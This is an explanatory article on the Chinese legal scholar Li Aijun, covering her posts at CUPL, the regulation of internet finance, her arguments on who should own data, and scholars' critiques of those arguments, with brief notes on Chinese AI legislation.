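# Li Aijun: career and work in finance, data and AI law

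## Who is Li Aijun, and what has Li done in finance law?

Li Aijun (李爱君) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on finance law, financial regulation, data law and the law of artificial intelligence. She has been a professor at China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL, 中国政法大学) in Beijing since at least 2018. The firmest evidence about her career comes from the author notes to two of her papers, *数据权利属性与法律特征* ("The Attributes and Legal Characteristics of Data Rights", 2018) and *论数据权利归属与取得* ("On the Attribution and Acquisition of Data Rights", 2020). Both papers are about data, although finance comes first in her own list of fields.

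A finance lawyer in China in the 2010s could easily come to work on data. *Internet Finance in China*, a book whose authors coined the term "internet finance" in 2012, lists the use of big data in financial activities among the main types of internet finance, along with mobile payments, online lending and crowdfunding. Li worked at an institute for the law of that industry. She does not explain her turn to data in the 2020 paper, so this connection is only a plausible reading of her career.

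### Internet finance and its regulation

Internet finance (互联网金融) was the Chinese term in the 2010s for payments, lending, fundraising and investment products that firms offered online. "Fintech" later became the more common word, though *Wait and See or Whack a Mole* (2022), an article on Chinese regulation, treats the two as distinct. The industry had political support early on, and in 2014 Premier Li Keqiang made its healthy development a policy priority.

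Peer-to-peer (P2P) lending soon tested that goodwill. A P2P website matches individual lenders with people or small firms that want to borrow, without a bank in between. Peng Bing (2018) reports in *非法集资与 P2P 网贷* ("Illegal Fundraising and P2P Lending") that, by an incomplete count, China had nearly 2,000 such companies and more than 100 billion yuan in loans in 2014, the most of any country. Many of the platforms had been offline private lenders before they moved to the web. Within about a year, more than a hundred of them failed or their operators ran off. Peng, of Peking University, argued that all P2P lending was legally a form of illegal fundraising but met a real demand for credit. Peng therefore recommended that regulators write safe-harbour rules, setting out when a platform could operate lawfully, and let the business grow within them.

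Regulation tightened quickly from the summer of 2015. In July, ten central agencies issued joint guidelines on internet finance. Peng (2018), in *如何监管专业放贷组织* ("How to Regulate Professional Lenders"), includes them in a rapid series of measures, along with a judicial interpretation on private lending and rules on online payments. In April 2016, government bodies received a plan for a national clean-up of internet finance. That August, the banking regulator and three other agencies adopted interim rules for P2P platforms (Liu Donggen and Tao Ran, 2017, *P2P网贷平台的风险和防范*, "Risks of P2P Platforms and Their Prevention"). An official text of the clean-up plan became public only on 13 October 2016. The law firm Han Kun's client guide to the campaign, *互联网金融风险整治，看这一篇就够了* (2016), lists six companion plans, on P2P lending, equity crowdfunding, online asset management, non-bank payments, online insurance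 and financial advertising.

By then, practitioners had to know the law on internet finance. *Internet finance in China* (Wan, 2017), a practice note for lawyers, covers payment licences, filing requirements for P2P platforms, caps on loan amounts and limits on foreign shareholding.

Xu Duoqi (2018), in *互联网金融风险的社会特性与监管创新* ("Social Characteristics of Internet Finance Risk and Regulatory Innovation"), describes how regulation moved from a tolerant style to a principle-based one and finally to a campaign style. Xu attributes much of the earlier rules' failure to the structure of supervision. China divided the work between the central bank and three commissions, for banking, securities and insurance, and these bodies had little technology for tracking risks that spread fast through online networks. Xu wanted regulators to share information and to use technology in supervision. The outcome for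 P2P lending was harsher than anything Peng had proposed. Johnston, Chen and colleagues recount how the central government eventually reversed its policy and in effect closed the sector.

### Posts and education

The 2018 note lists Li as a professor and doctoral supervisor (a professor who can supervise PhD students) at CUPL's Internet Finance Law Research Institute (互联网金融法律研究院), with postdoctoral research in economics (经济学博士后). Postdoctoral research normally follows a doctorate and is not itself a degree. The note does not give the subject of Li's doctorate, the university that awarded it or where she did the postdoctoral work.

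The 2020 note is fuller. It describes Li as a woman from Qufu, in Shandong province, and adds three positions to the professorship:

- head (院长) of the Internet Finance Law Research Institute;
- director of CUPL's centre on big data and the legal system (大数据与法制研究中心);
- researcher at the financial research centre of the State Council Counsellors' Office (国务院参事室金融研究中心).

The 2018 note lists Li as a member of the institute and the 2020 note lists her as its head, but this doesn't establish that she was promoted in between. The 2018 note is a single line, and she may already have held some or all of the other positions when she wrote it. Neither note includes the date she joined CUPL or the founding date of the institute or the centre, and both are too old to establish which posts she holds today.

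The Counsellors' Office is an advisory body under the State Council, China's central government. The premier appoints its counsellors, many of them senior scholars or people from outside the Communist Party, to study policy questions and send the government their opinions and proposals. The office has no regulatory role. Li's title in the 2020 note is researcher (研究员) at the office's financial research centre, not counsellor (参事). The position links her to a body that advises the government, but it does not show that the government took any particular advice from her.

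Li's institute is separate from CUPL's similarly named Law and Fintech Institute, whose director, according to its *About Us* page, is Binghao Zhao, a scholar of commercial law, financial technology and digital law.

### Work in finance law

The author notes contain more about Li's posts in finance law than about her views on it, and neither mentions a finance book. In the 2020 paper, Li cites only one earlier work of her own, the 2018 paper on data rights.

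According to its funding line, Li wrote the 2020 paper with a grant from the Beijing Social Science Fund for a project on the basic theory of how central and regional financial regulation should be coordinated (中央金融监管与区域金融监管协调机制基础理论研究). P2P lending had made that a practical question, because a platform could have its office in one city and its lenders all over China. Johnston and colleagues say this spread of losses is why government could not stay out of the sector's failures. It is unknown whether Li had P2P lending in mind when she proposed the project. The paper is about who should own data, and it does not discuss how central and regional regulators should divide their work.

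## What does Li argue about data and AI?

Li argues that data can be the object of a civil right and that the law should specify who holds that right. In her view, data that identifies a person should belong to that person, and other data to whoever invested in producing it. She argued for the right in 2018 and for this allocation in 2020. Her views on AI law are much harder to establish.

### Data as the object of a civil right

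A civil right has a holder, a content (what the holder may do or demand) and an object. In the 2018 paper, Li starts with the object because she thinks its nature determines the nature of the right. She defines data as a digital record of facts and activities, and information as what the data expresses.

Li defines a data right as a legally justified claim to hold data, to get it back, or to have others recognise the legal effect of a fact about it. She takes this almost word for word from a general definition of rights in a jurisprudence textbook edited by Zhang Wenxian, replacing "a thing" with "data". The definition fits data imperfectly because someone who sends a file, unlike someone who lends a book, usually keeps a copy. "Getting it back" would therefore have to mean something like making the recipient delete their copy.

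Li then applies three tests for whether data can be the object of a right. The object must lie outside the human body, since a person holds rights and cannot also be their object. A holder must be able to control it exclusively. It must also be independent, with an interest of its own. Data easily meets the first test. On independence, Li argues that a record can be separated from the person whose activity it describes, and that people want the content of data rather than the bits.

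Control is the difficult requirement. Li accepts that nobody can occupy data as they occupy a house, and that an agreement between two parties does not bind a third who obtains a copy. She answers that the law can create exclusive control, as it does for intellectual property. This argument is close to circular. If control created by law is enough, almost anything passes the test, and whether the law should create that control is still an open question. Her example is the European Union's right to data portability, which lets people obtain a copy of their personal data and, where technically feasible, have one company send it directly to another. But this right doesn't let them exclude everyone else from the data.

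Li concludes that data rights are a new kind of civil right, with aspects of property, personality and state sovereignty. For the property aspect, she looks at whether data has economic value and whether holders can transfer it. Her main example is a deal in which a Guiyang data investment company gave Beijing Yuxun Technology a right to use data, valued at 2 million yuan, in exchange for 15% of Yuxun's shares. Shares are property under Chinese civil law, so Li reasons that data exchanged for them must have economic value too.

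Li discusses the personality aspect more fully in the 2020 paper. A personality right is a civil right that protects the person, such as the right to one's name, likeness, reputation or privacy, and its holder cannot part with it. Li argues that data with this kind of content shares the character of the right. For instance, a face in a recognition system is a likeness. The abstract of the 2018 paper lists state sovereignty as the third aspect. In 2020 Li says that private ownership of data best protects national sovereignty, but she doesn't explain how. An explanation would help, because sovereignty belongs to a state, while a civil right usually belongs to a private holder.

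### Who should own data?

The 2020 paper is partly a response to failures of enforcement. Chinese consumer and cybersecurity law already imposed duties on companies that collected personal information, yet leaks and illegal sales continued. Li mentions a leak of more than 100 million records from the Huazhu hotel group. She blames the law for imposing many duties on companies without giving the data subject, the person the data describes, a matching right to enforce.

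Li compares no ownership, state ownership and private ownership of data. Having no owner might mean that nobody may use the data, which would waste a valuable resource, or that everybody may, which would cause disorder and exhaust the data. State ownership would weaken the incentive to develop data technology and leave little room for the market. Li therefore chooses private ownership, by which she means ownership by individuals, companies and other organisations.

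The claim about exhaustion seems odd because a file, unlike a pasture grazed bare, is still there after a thousand people have used it. Li later describes data as something many people can use at once without loss. Her more plausible point is that people become afraid to provide personal data if anyone can collect and sell it. That is a reason to control misuse, but whether it is also a reason for ownership depends on whether privacy law could do the same job.

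Within private ownership, Li assigns ownership of identifiable personal data to the data subject. She argues that if the company holding the data owned it, people could not defend themselves when someone stole or abused it. This seems too strong, since a photographer can own a portrait while the sitter keeps the right to object to how others use it.

Data that doesn't identify anyone goes to those who put time, money and labour into producing it. Li supports this with an economist, a philosopher and a European directive:

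- **Ronald Coase** showed that if bargaining cost nothing, a right would end up with whoever valued it most, regardless of who had it first. Since bargaining does have costs, the initial allocation matters. Li follows Richard Posner's extension of the idea, that where these costs stay high, the law should give the right directly to the user to whom it is worth most.
- **John Locke** held that people who mix their labour with something in its natural state make it their own. Li applies this to the work of producing and developing data. She also quotes Locke's limit, that people may take only what they can use before it spoils, but doesn't say what the limit means for data, which doesn't spoil.
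- **The EU's 1996 database directive** gives database makers an exclusive right for 15 years if they invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents. The database need not be original enough for copyright. This is the closest legal model for Li's rule, although she proposes no time limit of her own.

Coase's and Locke's theories can assign the same data to different owners. Suppose a small shop compiles sales data worth 10,000 yuan to itself and 100,000 yuan to a national chain, and the two cannot easily negotiate. Locke's argument would give the data to the shop, while Posner's would give it to the chain. Li names both the investor and the highest-value user as owners but gives no rule for choosing between them.

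Li accepts derivative acquisition of data, which rests on someone's earlier right, as in a purchase through a data exchange. But she rejects first occupation, a form of original acquisition in which the first person to take an ownerless thing becomes its owner. She argues that letting the first taker shut out the rest would waste data that many people can use at once, and that personal data is bound up with the person. The point about waste is a good one, but it also counts against Li's own rule, since an investor with an exclusive right can shut others out too.

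Qian Ziyu (2021), then a doctoral candidate at Peking University, takes a different position in *论数据财产权的构建* ("On the Construction of Data Property Right"). Qian argues that whoever lawfully collects data gains a property right in it by original acquisition. People's rights over their personal information limit this right but remain separate from it.

### A shop's customer records

Under Li's rule, if a shop keeps the names, phone numbers and purchases of 5,000 loyalty-card members, each customer owns the data about them, and the shop needs consent to collect and use it. If the shop then removes the names and phone numbers and merges the purchases into weekly totals, so that nobody can identify a customer or reverse the process, the resulting data belongs to the shop, which paid to collect and process it. If the shop only swaps the names for code numbers and keeps the key, it can still restore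 the records, and they remain the customers' data.

The change of owner needs more explanation than Li gives it. If the customers owned their records, the shop has turned the property of 5,000 people into its own asset without paying them. Li doesn't say whether they must agree to the anonymisation.

A second problem arises if a competitor copies the anonymised file. In the 2020 paper, Li includes irreversibly anonymised personal information in a class of data that anyone may freely obtain and use without legal consequences, but in the same passage she gives the investor the property right in such data. The competitor cannot be both free to take the file and liable for taking it. Perhaps Li means only that anonymised data is exempt from the consent rules for personal information, which would remove the contradiction, but she doesn't say so.

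### Do consent and trade prove ownership?

Li's legal case for the data subject relies largely on consent requirements. Article 29 of China's consumer protection law requires businesses to get consumers' consent before they collect or use personal information, and Articles 41 and 42 of the cybersecurity law contain similar rules for network operators. Li infers from these rules that the information belongs to the person whose consent the company needs.

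A consent requirement doesn't necessarily imply a property right, because the veto it gives someone may protect dignity or privacy instead. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, yet on Li's own 2018 test the body cannot be the object of any right. In *The Legal Construction of Data Property Rights*, Ji describes the EU as having strict privacy rules but refusing to treat data as property. The database right that Li cites doesn't change this, because it rewards the maker of a collection and gives nothing to the people described in it.

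Trade is better evidence, but it supports a narrower point. The Guiyang deal shows that a company would give up shares for access to data. But a contract can provide access without anyone owning the data, and it binds only its parties, whereas a property right also binds everyone else. Zhou Hanhua (2023), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes a similar point in *数据确权的误区* ("Misconceptions about Assigning Data Rights"), comparing packaged data products to consulting services, which firms sold long before big data without any special property right.

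Li also relies on the data exchanges that local governments promoted, counting 57 founded from February 2014 onwards. According to research that Zhou cites, trading on them was low in volume and quality and high in risk. Zhou blames the attempt to sell data separately from the business in which it is useful. In *数据何以确权* ("How to Assign Rights in Data"), Wang Liming (2023), a civil law scholar at Renmin University, blames unclear rights, because buyers cannot tell whom to negotiate with or whether the seller may sell. If Wang is right, the exchanges show that property rights in data are needed, but not that they already exist.

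Li's remaining legal argument concerns Article 127 of the 2017 General Provisions of the Civil Law, later carried into the Civil Code. Under this article, where other laws protect data and online virtual property, those laws apply. Li argues that the legislature implicitly recognized data as property by placing it next to virtual property. Wang reads the article as a declaration that interests in data deserve civil protection, without the details. Zhou thinks it merely confirms the protection that courts already gave. The wording is sparse enough to allow all three readings, so it gives Li's argument little support.

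### Does anyone need to own data?

Zhou challenges the premise of Li's question, using a distinction that the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew in 1972. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a right must first buy it at a price its holder accepts, while under a liability rule they may infringe it and pay compensation afterwards. Property rules work when bargaining costs are low. Zhou argues that these costs are high for big data, because many parties collect, combine and reuse the same records, so only liability rules are practical. Li and Zhou both start from Coase's point about bargaining costs, but Li concludes that the law should define an owner, while Zhou concludes that it should not try to.

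Zhou adds that Chinese law already protects data more strongly than a liability rule would. Criminal law punishes the theft of personal information, and companies can sue over copied data under unfair competition law. Zhejiang courts decided ten such disputes by judgment between 2016 and mid-2021 and found unfair competition in nine. New property rights would therefore add little protection. They could also do harm, because if every customer, platform and analyst held a right in the same dataset, each could block the others, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. The European Commission considered a property right for producers of non-personal data in 2017, but dropped the idea after broad opposition, including from industry.

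These two objections are hard to reconcile. If the new rights had only liability-rule protection, their holders could claim compensation but not block anyone. Zhou could reply that working out whom to compensate is a serious burden, which seems right for a dataset with millions of sources, but less so for a shop's sales records.

Wang wants the law to assign rights but divides them differently from Li. Those who process data would get a property right in the whole collection, and the people and businesses the data comes from would keep prior rights in their own part. The review site Dianping, for example, would own its body of reviews. Users would keep their rights over account details, purchase records and location data, and these rights would take priority over Dianping's property right. Restaurants could look up, copy and correct the data they had supplied.

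The shop therefore has a property right in its customer database from the start, while customers can still see, correct or in some cases delete their entries. Anonymisation ends the customers' connection with the data and needs no transfer of ownership. Like Li, Wang appeals to Locke and to the processor's labour. But Wang protects personal information through personality rights, separate from property in data, and so avoids Li's step from consent to ownership. This makes Wang's scheme more workable than Li's, at least for datasets that mix personal details with a company's own work.

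Wang also challenges Zhou's confidence in unfair competition law, because it mainly covers disputes between competing businesses and doesn't define what a data holder may license or sell. When Taobao sued a company called Meijing, the court protected the labour Taobao had put into a data product. Zhou cites the case as proof that existing law works, but Wang objects that the court left open whether Taobao had a property right.

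Other scholars have also come to favour giving rights to the data producer. Liu Wenjie (2023), in *数据产权的法律表达* ("The Legal Expression of Data Property"), would give the producer a single comprehensive initial right, from which narrower rights could be derived. This agrees with Li's rule for non-personal data but is hard to reconcile with her idea that people own the data about themselves.

### The Data Twenty Measures and later legislation

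Li's two papers came before the main national policy on the subject, the Data Twenty Measures (数据二十条), which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in December 2022. The document covers basic institutions for data and provides for three rights: to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to operate data products. As a rough example, a shop might hold its sales records, an analytics firm might process them, and a third company might sell forecasts based on them.

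The document emphasizes use over ownership, so it largely leaves the question Li asked in 2020 unaddressed. Zhou reads all three as rights of use and thinks the debate over ownership can stop. Wang thinks the document supports separate rights for sources and processors, but points out that a policy document cannot replace national legislation. According to Wang, in 2023 no national law or administrative regulation specifically defined rights in data.

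Local legislators had been cautious too. A draft of Shenzhen's data regulations proposed a "data right", but the version adopted in 2021 protects "property interests" in data products and services instead. Suzhou's 2022 regulations came closer to the national policy, with provisions on holding data, processing it and operating data products. Zhou doubts that even these provisions created a new right.

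The matter was still unsettled several years later. Shi Jianzhong (2025), a professor at CUPL, describes the data property regime as vague in *数据分层确权的法理构造* ("The Legal Structure of Layered Data Rights") and proposes layers of rights that vary in strength. In May 2026, a senior judge of the Supreme People's Court said that courts would refine their rules on data rights, data transactions and AI-generated content during 2026–2030 (Xinhua, *China to refine AI-related legal framework*, 2026). Yan Binbin (2026) was still arguing for a new data property right in *领域法视域下新型数据财产权的确立与建构* ("Establishing and Constructing a New Data Property Right").

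### AI law

The author note to the 2020 paper lists AI law among Li's research fields, so she regarded it as part of her work by then. The note doesn't include her views on the subject, and the paper has no theory of AI law. The closest passage is the remark about face recognition, which concerns the data such a system uses and does not cover who should be responsible for the system's decisions.

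CUPL is prominent in Chinese debates on AI legislation, but through people other than Li. In March 2024, Zhang, Yang and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a scholars' draft of a national AI law. The drafting group's seven named members, each from a different institution, included Zhang Linghan of CUPL but not Li.

The draft would let developers train models on other people's copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use differed from the data's original purpose, did not interfere with its normal use and did not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would have to mark the source clearly. Li's 2020 rule for investors has no comparable exception, so under that rule a company would presumably have to buy access to someone else's dataset before training a model on it.

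The draft has no legal force, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. By June 2026 the government had said it would step up research on AI legislation and move drafting forward, according to *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI Legislation"), a 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*.
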